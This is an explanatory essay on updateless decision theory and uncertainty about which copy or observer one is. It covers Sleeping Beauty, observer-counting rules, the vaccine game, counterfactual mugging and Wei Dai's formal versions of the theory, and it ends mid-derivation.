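# Updateless decision theory and uncertainty about which copy or observer one is

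## What is uncertainty about who or where you are, and why does it matter to a choice?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent who follows it works out which complete rule of behaviour would do best, judged from the standpoint it had before observing anything, and keeps to that rule whatever it later observes. In textbook decision theory, the agent instead revises its beliefs as evidence arrives and picks the act that looks best given its latest beliefs. UDT grew out of puzzles about agents who have copies or memory gaps and so cannot tell which of several people they are, or which of several moments they are in.

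Self-locating uncertainty, also called indexical uncertainty, is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Most of it is ordinary, as in two examples from Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*: a sailor with a detailed map and a broken GPS, and a woman who has fogged up her watch in the shower. But such uncertainty can remain even when someone has all the facts about the world. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every truth about it. They know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

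If one of the gods found out which mountain he lives on, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new fact about the world. Lewis considered the objection that there may be a second world, with all the same qualities, in which the gods have swapped places, and each god just doesn't know which of the two worlds is his. He replied that even if a god knew which world was his, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he lives on.

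The gods have nothing to decide, but in a story from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the missing knowledge changes what someone does. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess. When he came to believe "I am making a mess", he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. A belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Philosophers dispute whether action always needs a first-person thought like this one, though in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) Perry still held that some indexicals are essential.

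### Marking a place in a world

In philosophy, a possible world is a way things could be that settles every question of fact. On the usual account, to believe something is to hold that the actual world is in a certain set of possible worlds. This account is too coarse to describe what the gods don't know, because they have already narrowed the possibilities to a single world.

Lewis found the remedy in an older example of W. V. Quine's. A dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to be up on a roof. Some possible world contains a cat just like this one safe on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants that world or fears it. Quine suggested marking a point in the world and looking at what is happening to the cat there. A possible world together with a marked individual and time is called a centred world, and it represents "I am this one, now". Each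 god has ruled out all but one possible world but still has two centred worlds left. Milano distinguishes the two kinds of belief by asking whether moving the mark around inside a world ever changes whether the belief is true. Moving it never changes whether Easter Island is 3,700 km from Lima, but it can change whether "I am at these coordinates" is true.

Another of Lewis's cases, about an amnesiac called Lingens, shows why a decision should need the mark. Lingens is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor of the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the Widener library, where it is up. He has also read that an amnesiac is lost in each library, and he knows he is one of the two. A world in which both men go downstairs turns out well for the man at Stanford and badly for the man at Widener, so Lingens cannot say whether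 he would like that world until he knows which man he is.

### Credence, updating and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Updating means replacing one's credences with credences conditional on what one has just learned. Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone takes one out without looking. Her credence that she has the two-headed coin is 1/2. She tosses it and sees heads. The likelihood of heads, meaning its probability under each hypothesis, is 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 for the fair one. Multiplying each likelihood by her initial credence of 1/2 gives 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives her a new credence of 2/3 that she has the two-headed coin.

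The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Our coin-tosser can take a bet that wins her $3 if the coin is two-headed and loses her $3 if it is fair. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, the bet has an expected value of zero before the toss and 2/3 × $3 − 1/3 × $3 = $1 after it.

Lewis asked how decision theory changes if centred worlds replace possible worlds, and answered "very little". Credences and utilities attach to a finer set of possibilities, and the rest stays the same. But he passed over a problem with updating. Under ordinary updating, anything with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever further evidence arrives. Yet someone who is certain in January that it is January should not still be certain of it in February, as Bradley (2007) points out in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or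 Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*. Beliefs about one's own place go out of date simply because time passes, and it is far from obvious how one's other beliefs should change when they do.

### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) presents the case that led to a large literature on this uncertainty. On Sunday, researchers explain an experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings all feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

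Another version, which *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses copies instead of amnesia. No Beauty exists before the coin toss, which determines whether an incubator creates one person or two. If the incubator creates two, they are identical and wake up in separate, identical rooms.

Halfers answer 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, she knew then that she would wake up, and she has now woken up, so she has learned nothing. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) puts the argument through Bayes's theorem: waking has probability 1 on heads and probability 1 overall, so dividing one by the other leaves the original 1/2 alone. (In the version with copies there was no Sunday, and so no earlier credence for anyone to keep. A halfer there needs some other ground.)

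Thirders answer 1/3, and they can argue for this quickly by counting wakings. If the experiment is run a hundred times, about fifty wakings will follow heads and about a hundred will follow tails, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. Halfers can reply that one should count experiments instead, and the coin lands heads in about half of those. Armstrong thinks nothing in the idea of a long-run frequency settles which count is right, and it is hard to see what would.

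Elga therefore argued for 1/3 without counting. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would be in one of two situations that feel exactly alike and lie in the same possible world, so she should divide her credence evenly between them. The two tails situations therefore deserve equal credence from the start. If she learned instead that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could wait until that night to toss the coin, and 1/2 is the right credence that an untossed fair coin will land heads. So heads-and-Monday deserves the same credence as tails-and-Monday. The three credences are equal and sum to 1, and heads holds in only one of the situations, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

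The even split over the two tails situations relies on a principle of indifference, which has critics. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) imagines infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers. A duplicate who gives every number equal credence must give each one zero, yet is certain to have some number, which violates a standard axiom of probability. This is a real problem for the general principle, but it matters little here because there are only two wakings and many halfers make the same even split anyway.

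The camps' underlying disagreement is about what Beauty learns. If her evidence is "I wake up at some point during the experiment", the halfers are right that she was sure of it beforehand. If it is "I am awake today", heads makes it less likely, because after heads she sleeps through one of the days. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) favors 1/3 for this reason. Elga also defended 1/3, but not on this ground. He agreed that Beauty gets no new information, in the sense of information that rules out a possible world, and concluded that a rational person's credence can change without any.

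Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, sharpens the thought about being awake today by letting Beauty dream. Suppose she has a lucid dream on both days, before any waking. In the dream she doesn't know which day it is, and nothing has happened that bears on the coin. If she treats the days as equally likely and independent of the toss, each combination of day and coin gets 1/4. Being woken eliminates heads-and-Tuesday, so the other three get 1/3 each. Even if she doesn't treat the days as equally likely, her credence in heads drops below 1/2 on waking as long as she gave heads-and-Tuesday some credence in the dream. A halfer can object that the original Beauty has no dreams. Ackermans replies that nothing in the original story rules them out, and it does seem strange that her answer should depend on whether she dreamed.

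Armstrong describes the standoff as a clash of three intuitions: Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, it should also be 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday, and she should update on that news in the ordinary way. These cannot all be true. Thirders reject the first. Lewis, who defended the halfer position in a 2001 reply to Elga, rejected the second. His Beauty wakes with credence 1/2 in heads-and-Monday and 1/4 in each of the tails situations, so when she learns that it is not Tuesday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers accept both credences of 1/2 and reject ordinary updating. By Ackermans's count, most published positions are thirder. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that some people consider the problem ill-posed.

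### Three rules for counting observers

These answers follow from general rules about how the existence of observers like you should affect your credence in a world. Each rule can be written as a likelihood, which you multiply by your prior and then rescale, just as with the coins in the drawer. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares three of these rules.

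Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the likelihood of a world is proportional to the number of observers in it who have your evidence. For Beauty, it makes sense to count each waking as an observer. There is one waking with her evidence if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so heads gets weight 1, tails gets weight 2, and her credence in heads is 1/3.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you choose a reference class, the set of observers among whom you might have found yourself. The likelihood of a world is the fraction of the reference class in that world who have your evidence. If the class is all the wakings in the experiment, the fraction is one out of one for heads and two out of two for tails, so the weights are equal and the credence in heads is 1/2.

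SSA with the minimal reference class includes only observers who have exactly the same evidence as oneself. The fraction is then 1 in every world that contains such an observer, so the rule only eliminates worlds that contain none. Heads and tails both remain possible, and the credence is again 1/2.

The two forms of SSA give different answers once Beauty learns that it is Monday. If the reference class includes all the wakings, Beauty has that evidence in the single heads waking but in only one of the two tails wakings.

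| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | After learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, all wakings in the experiment | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, minimal reference class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rows match the positions of the thirders, Lewis and the double halfers. The same rows apply to the version with copies if we replace "it is Monday" with "I am in the first room", so they give a halfer the justification that was missing in that version.

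SSA's answer depends, awkwardly, on the choice of reference class. If the class also includes a million bystanders, the fractions become 1 in 1,000,001 for heads and 2 in 1,000,002 for tails. Their ratio is very nearly one to two, so the halfer's rule now gives a credence in heads close to 1/3. SIA's answer doesn't depend on the choice of class, but it is sensitive to the number of wakings. If tails meant a million wakings, Beauty would wake up practically certain of tails.

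### What an act brings about, and what it is evidence for

A choice depends on how one evaluates acts as well as on one's credences, and copies complicate both. Suppose that, in the version with copies, both women know the coin landed tails. Each has a button that takes one chocolate from her and gives the other woman three, and each cares only about her own chocolates. They have the same mind and the same evidence, so each is almost certain that they will do the same thing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in which two isolated people would both do better if they both cooperated than if they both refused, though each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

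Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two events can be correlated without either influencing the other, and that on this view a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. Pressing the button in one room doesn't affect the button in the other. A causal reasoner therefore takes some fixed credence that her copy presses, and finds that pressing leaves her one chocolate worse off whatever that credence is. She and her copy both refuse, and neither gains anything. The same reasoning applies to a single person with amnesia. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes the intuition behind CDT as the idea that departing from one's plan now causes no change at the other moments one cannot tell apart from this one.

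Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how well the agent can expect things to go, given that she performs them. If she presses, her copy almost certainly presses too, and she gains a net two chocolates. If she refuses, her copy almost certainly refuses too, and she gets nothing. So she and her copy both press. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states exactly how causal and evidential reasoning differ for an agent with amnesia. When she considers changing her action, a causal reasoner assumes that she keeps the old action at every other point she cannot distinguish from this one, while an evidential reasoner assumes that she makes the same change at all of them.

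Different pairings of decision theory and counting rule can lead to the same choices. Armstrong observes that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally decides just as a causal reasoner who uses SIA does. The SIA user counts the second tails waking when she sets her credence, while the evidential reasoner counts it when she adds up the consequences of her decision. Nobody could therefore tell from Beauty's bets alone whether she was a halfer or a thirder. Armstrong goes further and concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. The LessWrong post defends the opposite view, that beliefs about one's place should be based on evidence and don't need to be justified by the choices they lead to. This disagreement leaves open which probabilities an agent should use when it cannot tell which copy it is, and whether it needs any.

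## Why did puzzles about copies lead to a theory that does not update?

UDT grew out of a suspicion that an agent with copies needs no probability of being one copy rather than another. In the LessWrong post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2009) started from the independence axiom, one of the assumptions that justify maximizing expected utility, rather than from what Sleeping Beauty should believe. He argued that the axiom fails when an agent is uncertain about which copy or observer it is.

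### An assumption about separate worlds

Under the axiom of independence, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer pA + (1−p)C, a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, to pB + (1−p)C. Suppose a coin toss will settle whether you get a week off, and you would rather spend it in Rome than in Paris. Then you should plan on Rome, whatever you would do if you lost the toss. Only one of the two results will happen, so what would happen under one is no reason to change your preference under the other.

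Expected utility averages an act's value over the possible worlds, which only makes sense if you can value its result in one world without looking at the others.

Economists have disputed the axiom since the 1950s for reasons unrelated to copies. Many people prefer a sure million euros to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but choose the chance at five million when both options will probably pay nothing. These choices together violate the axiom, and *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, defends these choices as rational. Dai accepted the axiom when p is the probability of a world, but questioned it when p is the probability of being at a certain place within a world.

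### When the places share a world

Two copies in the same world are both real, and what one does can change the effect or value of what the other does.

A commenter under Dai's post worked through a case of the first sort. You enter a room twice, and your memory is wiped in between, so you can't tell the visits apart. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but at most once. Unless you randomize, you will press the same button on both visits. Pressing X twice is worth 2p × $100 on average. Pressing Y twice is worth (1 − (1−p)²) × $150, where the bracket is the chance of at least one success. Y is worth more when p is below 2/3, and X is worth more when p is above it. If the buttons always work, X earns $200 and Y only $150. But applying the axiom to a single visit seems to favor Y at every value of p, because $150 is better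 than $100.

The commenter also saw how to keep the axiom. The chance that Y pays on a given visit can be less than p, because you may already have collected the money. If you press Y on both visits, the chance is p(1 − p/2), and using that figure removes the contradiction. But the figure depends on what you do on the other visit, so you can't work out the value of pressing Y on this visit until you have decided what to do on the other.

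Dai's own example, the vaccine game, is about how much an act is worth. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to get it, so you press C. Your clone reasons the same way and also presses C, so one of you gets vaccine A and the other gets vaccine B.

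It is surprisingly hard to get this answer by the usual procedure, because the consequence of an action may have no fixed utility. Suppose the consequence of pressing A is "I get vaccine A". If the other person got B, this is just what you wanted. If the other person also got A, it adds nothing, and you would rather have had B.

When a reader asked where the axiom fails, Dai let p be the probability of being the original and substituted the two vaccines into the formula. The formula then implies that you should prefer "A for both" to "B for the original, A for the clone" if and only if you prefer "A for the original, B for the clone" to "B for both". Each comparison changes only the original's vaccine, so by the axiom the clone's vaccine should make no difference. But anyone with your goal rejects the first preference and accepts the second.

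The alternative is to count consequences for the whole world. Then pressing A means both of you get A, pressing B means both get B, and pressing C means the two of you get one of each. These outcomes do have utilities. But each outcome is the same whichever room you are in, so if its utility is u, the expected utility is p × u + (1−p) × u, which equals u. The probability of being the original therefore doesn't affect your choice, and you would press C whether it was 1/2 or 1/100.

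Dai concluded that the "probability of being at a location" would have to get its meaning from its role in some extended decision theory. Until such a theory existed, he thought, it wasn't clear what the arguments about Sleeping Beauty were about.

Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, recast the game with two numbered rooms and buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", where both players win $100 if their buttons stand for different numbers. He asked what was so interesting about it. Dai replied that game theory handles this version easily because it accounts for how the players' choices interact, and that the solution never uses the probability of being in room 1. That seems right, and Slepnev's version shows this more clearly than the original.

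A stronger objection came in 2024, when a reader pointed out that pressing C isn't a gamble between the outcomes of pressing A and pressing B. Dai agreed, at least for an evidential reasoner. Such a reasoner expects her clone to do as she does, so for her A means two doses of A, B means two doses of B, and C means one of each. She can prefer C without violating any axiom. Dai guessed that in 2009 he had been assuming causal decision theory without noticing, and that the vaccine game was an argument against that theory. He thought the point about physical interaction still held, but phrased this as a question.

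The game may not count against causal decision theory either. Suppose a causal reasoner thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the clone. She thinks the other person will press C with probability q, and is otherwise equally likely to press A or B. The two vaccines then have a 1/2 chance of differing if she presses A or B, and a (1+q)/2 chance if she presses C, so she presses C as long as q is above zero.

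So the vaccine game doesn't refute the axiom. The weaker claim that remains is that when copies interact, you can't value an act at one place without a view about what happens at the others.

### From acts to strategies

Vladimir Nesov, who had been writing about related puzzles on LessWrong, drew the practical lesson in the same thread, proposing to compare whole strategies instead of individual acts. Each act is then part of a single decision. A strategy must prescribe the same act in situations you can't tell apart, so not knowing where you are limits which strategies are available. Information makes more of them available, because someone who can read her room number can do something different in each room. In the vaccine game, leaving randomizing aside, there are three strategies: everyone presses A, everyone presses B, or everyone presses C. The last is best, and players can work this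 out without asking how likely they are to be the original.

Nesov also thought the problem went beyond uncertainty about places, and that independence is only an approximation even for ordinary uncertainty about which world is real. The counterfactual mugging, a puzzle he had posed in March 2009, shows why. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gets you nothing. But before the toss, a strategy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

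The argument about copies led to an argument about updating. Updating removes from consideration the worlds that your observations exclude, which is harmless when worlds don't interact. The value of a strategy is then a sum of one part for heads and another for tails, and what you do after heads affects only the heads part. The act that is best for the whole sum is therefore still best after you remove tails. In the mugging, what you do after heads also affects the tails part, through the predictor, so removing tails leaves the $10,000 out of the sum. An agent that wants its acts to together form the best strategy has to keep the excluded worlds in the sum.

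Several readers objected to this. One said that you should keep the $100 because the game is over. The discussion then moved to an example without a predictor, in which a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist. Each could produce a little of what it values or a lot of what the other would have valued. Before the toss, the expected result is better by both agents' values if whichever one exists produces what the other would have valued. The same critic answered that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma spread over two worlds, and that nobody had supplied a mechanism to make the agents cooperate.

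That complaint is fair, because the example requires each agent to be able to tell whether the other would have kept the bargain, and the mugging requires a predictor for the same reason. Copies need neither, since they reason identically and so act alike. Nesov's extension therefore requires more than the argument about copies did. When someone pressed him for a mathematical statement of his theory, he said it was still a work in progress.

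A theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988 shows what an agent gives up under this extension. As *On The Independence Axiom* presents it, an agent satisfies independence if it carries out the plans it makes and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. An agent that pays the mugger meets the first condition but not the second. Critics usually say that when such an agent pays, it either acts against its own preferences or has tacitly replaced them.

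Scott Garrabrant, who works on the foundations of decision theory, stated the connection with updating more sharply in a 2022 comment that the post quotes. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. He concluded that all of utility theory is wrong, but the puzzles here don't require such a strong conclusion. If a dollar is always worth the same to you, the $4,950 is itself an expected utility, calculated for a strategy instead of for an act as in the textbook procedure.

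### The theory and the problems behind it

Dai published the first version of UDT, a design for a decision algorithm, on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Two of its features go back to the June discussion. First, the algorithm never explicitly updates. It can ignore worlds that its choice doesn't affect, but it doesn't set their probabilities to zero. Second, its utility function can depend on how all the possible worlds turn out taken together. Giving each world its own probability and utility is the special case in which the agent's preferences satisfy independence, meaning that its preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others.

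The name came afterwards. In September Dai applied the idea to puzzles about counting observers and to the absent-minded driver, who can't remember which exits he has already passed. In November, as the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records, he discussed axioms that imply Bayesian updating, and pointed out that the driver problem and the counterfactual mugging violate one of them. The August algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. In February 2010 Dai revised it to choose a complete policy, as Nesov's comment had suggested. In November 2010, *Another attempt to explain UDT* summed up the theory's treatment of copies as "You're all your copies at once."

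In June 2012, Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* gave ten problems that had motivated the first version. Sleeping Beauty comes first and indexical uncertainty in general second. Related problems on the list include how to choose if every possible world exists, and quantum immortality, the idea that if every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, you should expect to find yourself in the branches where you survive.

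The list also includes Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to what it expects you to do, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the more basic question of what a decision is and which of its consequences count. The remaining problems concern idealized reasoning machines: how one could have goals about the outside world and not just its own sensory inputs, how it should decide when it is unsure of a mathematical fact, and how it can avoid assuming that a computer could simulate the universe.

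One commenter doubted that quantum immortality belonged there, since older theories give the same answer once you have decided how much you care about each branch. Dai replied that before UDT he hadn't understood what a decision could change in a branching universe. He had even considered the idea that you choose which branch your consciousness continues into. Another commenter dismissively said he thought copies were no more mysterious than two robot arms that both move on a single command from one controller. That comparison is close to Nesov's proposal.

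The first link on the list is to Dai's *copying related probability question* (1997), which he wrote when he had no interest in AI. He wanted to know how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. In his example, an experimenter tosses a coin while you sleep and duplicates you if it lands heads. Dai asked how likely it is, when you wake up, that you are the clone. In the same discussion, Bostrom (1997) noted that the bets clones should take depend on whether they value money that goes to other clones.

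Five years later Dai announced that the Self-Sampling Assumption was incorrect, then took it back. Dai (2002) explained that he had forgotten that the copies' decisions interact. In his example, two copies of a person each choose option 1 or option 2. The first copy's choice wins the person a good television (option 1) or a worse one (option 2). The second copy's choice wins her a stereo (option 1) or the good television (option 2). Suppose she would prefer even the worse television to the stereo if she could have only one of them. A copy that doesn't know which it is, and values each prize separately, will choose option 2. The other copy will do the same, so the person ends up with two televisions instead of a television and a stereo. The vaccine game has the same structure.

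Dai (2006) described a rough alternative in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*. An ideal reasoner finds all the mathematical structures that contain it, decides which of them it cares about, and takes the option whose consequences across all of those it likes best, without ever asking which structure it is in. Dai later called this a "proto-UDT", according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

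Dai has since written that anthropic reasoning (reasoning from one's own existence and place in the world) first led him in this direction. In a March 2026 comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, he described UDT as partly the result of asking what happens without that axiom, and credited Nesov with extending the point beyond indexical uncertainty. He also recalled that the 2009 version used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, an approach he had called a "temporary placeholder". As far as he knew, nobody had yet found a replacement.

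## How does an updateless agent choose without asking which copy it is?

An updateless agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and counts the effects of that output everywhere the procedure runs. Dai's 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes this for an agent that is a computer program. Programs are a useful case because the same program can run in many places, and it is clear what it means for every run to give the same output.

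### Choosing an output

Dai represents the agent as a program, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that holds everything the agent remembers and perceives, and its output, Y, is the agent's decision. Dai also represents each possible world as a program, P, which runs through the whole history of that world. If the agent exists in that world, P calls S at some point, which means it passes S an input and continues based on the output. An execution history is the full record of one run of P. The agent has a list of world programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over their possible execution histories.

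When it receives X, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It picks a possible output Y to consider.
2. It looks for every place where a world program calls S with input X, and works out how the programs would run if S returned Y in all of those places.
3. It calculates the expected utility of those runs.
4. It does the same for every other possible output, and returns the best one.

An updateless agent doesn't need to ask which copy it is, because copies with the same input make the same choice. In the vaccine game, you and your clone wake up in identical rooms and each press one of three buttons. The world program calls the agent's program, S, once for each room. Both calls have the same input, because the rooms look alike and the two people have the same memories, so S returns the same output both times. If that output is "press C", both people press C, so S doesn't need the probability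 of being the original. If the rooms had different numbers painted on their walls, the inputs would differ, and S could return a different output for each room.

The output of S can also matter where S never runs. Suppose a world contains S′, a program written quite differently from S that always gives the same output. Choosing the output of S also settles the output of S′. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They can be partial, since another program might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. This is how the theory covers predictors, who may work out what S would do without running it.

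The agent can't foresee the result of every long computation, so it will usually be unsure what follows from a given output. Dai assumed that S contains a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but didn't say how to build one. The subroutine takes a proposed output and assigns probabilities to the ways the world programs might then run.

In the simplest case, where the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others, the utility function multiplies the value of each world's history by that world's prior probability and adds up the results. These weights represent the agent's uncertainty about which world is real, while its mathematical intuition represents its uncertainty about what a world program will do. No part of the decision procedure represents uncertainty about where in a world the agent is.

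### Choosing a policy

Six months later Dai found a problem with this procedure. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one. Both want to maximize the total. They would do well to follow a rule such as "choose A in room 1 and B in room 2".

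But the 2009 agent only considers what to return for the input it has received. In room 1, it considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which it has to guess. If it thinks A and B are equally likely on input 2, both of its options have an expected total of $10, and it has no reason to prefer either. The copy in room 2 is in the same position. If both break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. Guessing that the other copy will make the same choice doesn't help, because then both options are worth nothing.

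The copies would collect their $20 if we stipulated that the agent's mathematical intuition makes it certain, in room 1, that the other copy will choose B and, in room 2, that the other copy will choose A. But this looks like cheating, because whoever installs that intuition has already solved the problem for the agent. Nothing in a general method for reasoning about programs would favor this pair of guesses over the reverse.

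Dai said he had assumed that if S chose the best output for each input, the best overall strategy would follow automatically, because the different runs of S are logically correlated. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series about turning the theory into a workable algorithm, explains why this assumption fails by comparing the agent's runs in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. These players can still get stuck in a combination of choices that none of them can improve alone, even though another combination would be better for everyone.

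An agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Let r be its confidence, on seeing heads, that it would have asked for $10 on tails. The expected payoff is 10r dollars for asking for $10 and 20(1−r) dollars for asking for $20, so it should ask for $10 whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that is confident enough that it would ask for $10 whichever way the coin lands will therefore do so, making its expectation correct.

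Dai's remedy, which he called UDT1.1, was to choose a whole policy at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a three-page note that states both versions formally, gives the value of a policy as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here f is a policy, a function that assigns an output to every possible input. E is a combination of execution histories, one for each world program, and the sum runs over all combinations. M is the mathematical intuition, so M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as described in E if the agent followed f. U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest sum, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). In the 2009 version, the probability is M(X, Y, E), which depends on a single input X and its output Y instead of a whole policy.

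The search for f* doesn't involve X. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again, because it can look up its answers. A commenter under Dai's 2009 post had already made a similar suggestion, that the agent should imagine the giant lookup table its creator would have written with unlimited time, and return the entry for X.

There are four policies for the numbered rooms.

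| Output in room 1 | Output in room 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the policies tie for best, but the agent can now safely break the tie alphabetically. Both copies do the same calculation, so both choose the policy "A in room 1, B in room 2", and each then takes the action listed for its own room. In the coin example, the single best policy is to ask for $20 whatever the coin shows.

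An agent in a numbered room knows which copy it is, but it doesn't use the number as evidence about anything. As *UDT1.01* puts it, "Observations are for locating yourself", and the agent uses them to find an entry in its policy.

### Counterfactual mugging in numbers

*Towards a New Decision Theory* writes the counterfactual mugging, Nesov's puzzle about a predictor and a fair coin, as a short program. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, the program calls the predictor to work out what S would return on the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Heads and tails each have a weight of 1/2. With a perfect predictor and a utility of one per dollar, the policies compare as follows.

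| Answer to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays even though it has seen that the coin landed heads. It looks up "heads" as its input, but it still gives tails a weight of 1/2. If it had updated, that weight would be zero, and it would be comparing $0 with $100.

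*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing policies isn't enough to get this result. An agent could rank whole policies using probabilities that it had updated on seeing heads. It would then value the policy of paying at $0 and the policy of refusing at $100, and would refuse. The agent also has to stop updating its probabilities on what it observes, which is why the paper uses the name "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". Never updating isn't enough either if the agent still chooses single actions. The 2009 version does this, and it pays the mugger but can still fail in the numbered rooms.

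Paying can be worthwhile even if the predictor is imperfect. A policy of paying costs $50 on average, since the agent loses $100 half the time. The policy gains $5,000 on average if it raises the chance that the predictor predicts payment from zero to one, and proportionately less for a smaller increase. So paying is worthwhile as long as the predictor is more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment from an agent that would pay than from one that wouldn't, which a person who knows the agent slightly might achieve.

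*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure. Alice can show her opponent her card, and would like to when it is low. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high. An updateless player hides low cards too, so that her opponent can't tell which kind she is hiding. According to *UDT1.01*, Garrabrant plays *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, a party game about finding the secret werewolves, in a similar way. He refuses to say which side he is on, even when he is an innocent villager.

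### When the theory agrees with updating

One worry about an agent that never updates is that it can't learn. A blackjack player, for example, wants to respond to the cards in their hand, not the ones they might have had. Dai's post answers this worry with an example involving an urn.

An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them all, one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up, so confident mistakes greatly lower its score. Its input each time is the list of colors drawn so far. The possible worlds are the orders in which the balls could come out, all equally likely, and the agent wants the highest average score.

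The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those still in the urn. The agent says 5/10 before the first draw, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the first two were. These are the probabilities it would have reached by updating. The policy scores about −7.98 whatever order the balls are drawn in, while an agent that always said 1/2 would score −10.

The agent can work out what to say after a single red ball without updating. It only receives the input "red" in the orders that begin with red, which have half of the total weight. In 4/9 of these, the second ball is also red. In the orders that don't begin with red, the answer to "red" is never used, so they add the same amount to the value of every candidate answer and can't affect which one is best. The agent therefore only needs to compare each answer's average value over the orders that begin with red, multiplied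 by 1/2. An agent that updated would divide by that 1/2 to make the remaining probabilities sum to one, but this step is unnecessary because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

The same argument works in general. Take any input X, and hold fixed what the policy says about all other inputs. If preferences about different worlds are independent, the value of the policy is the sum of two parts:

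EU(f) = (sum over worlds where X arrives) + (sum over worlds where X never arrives).

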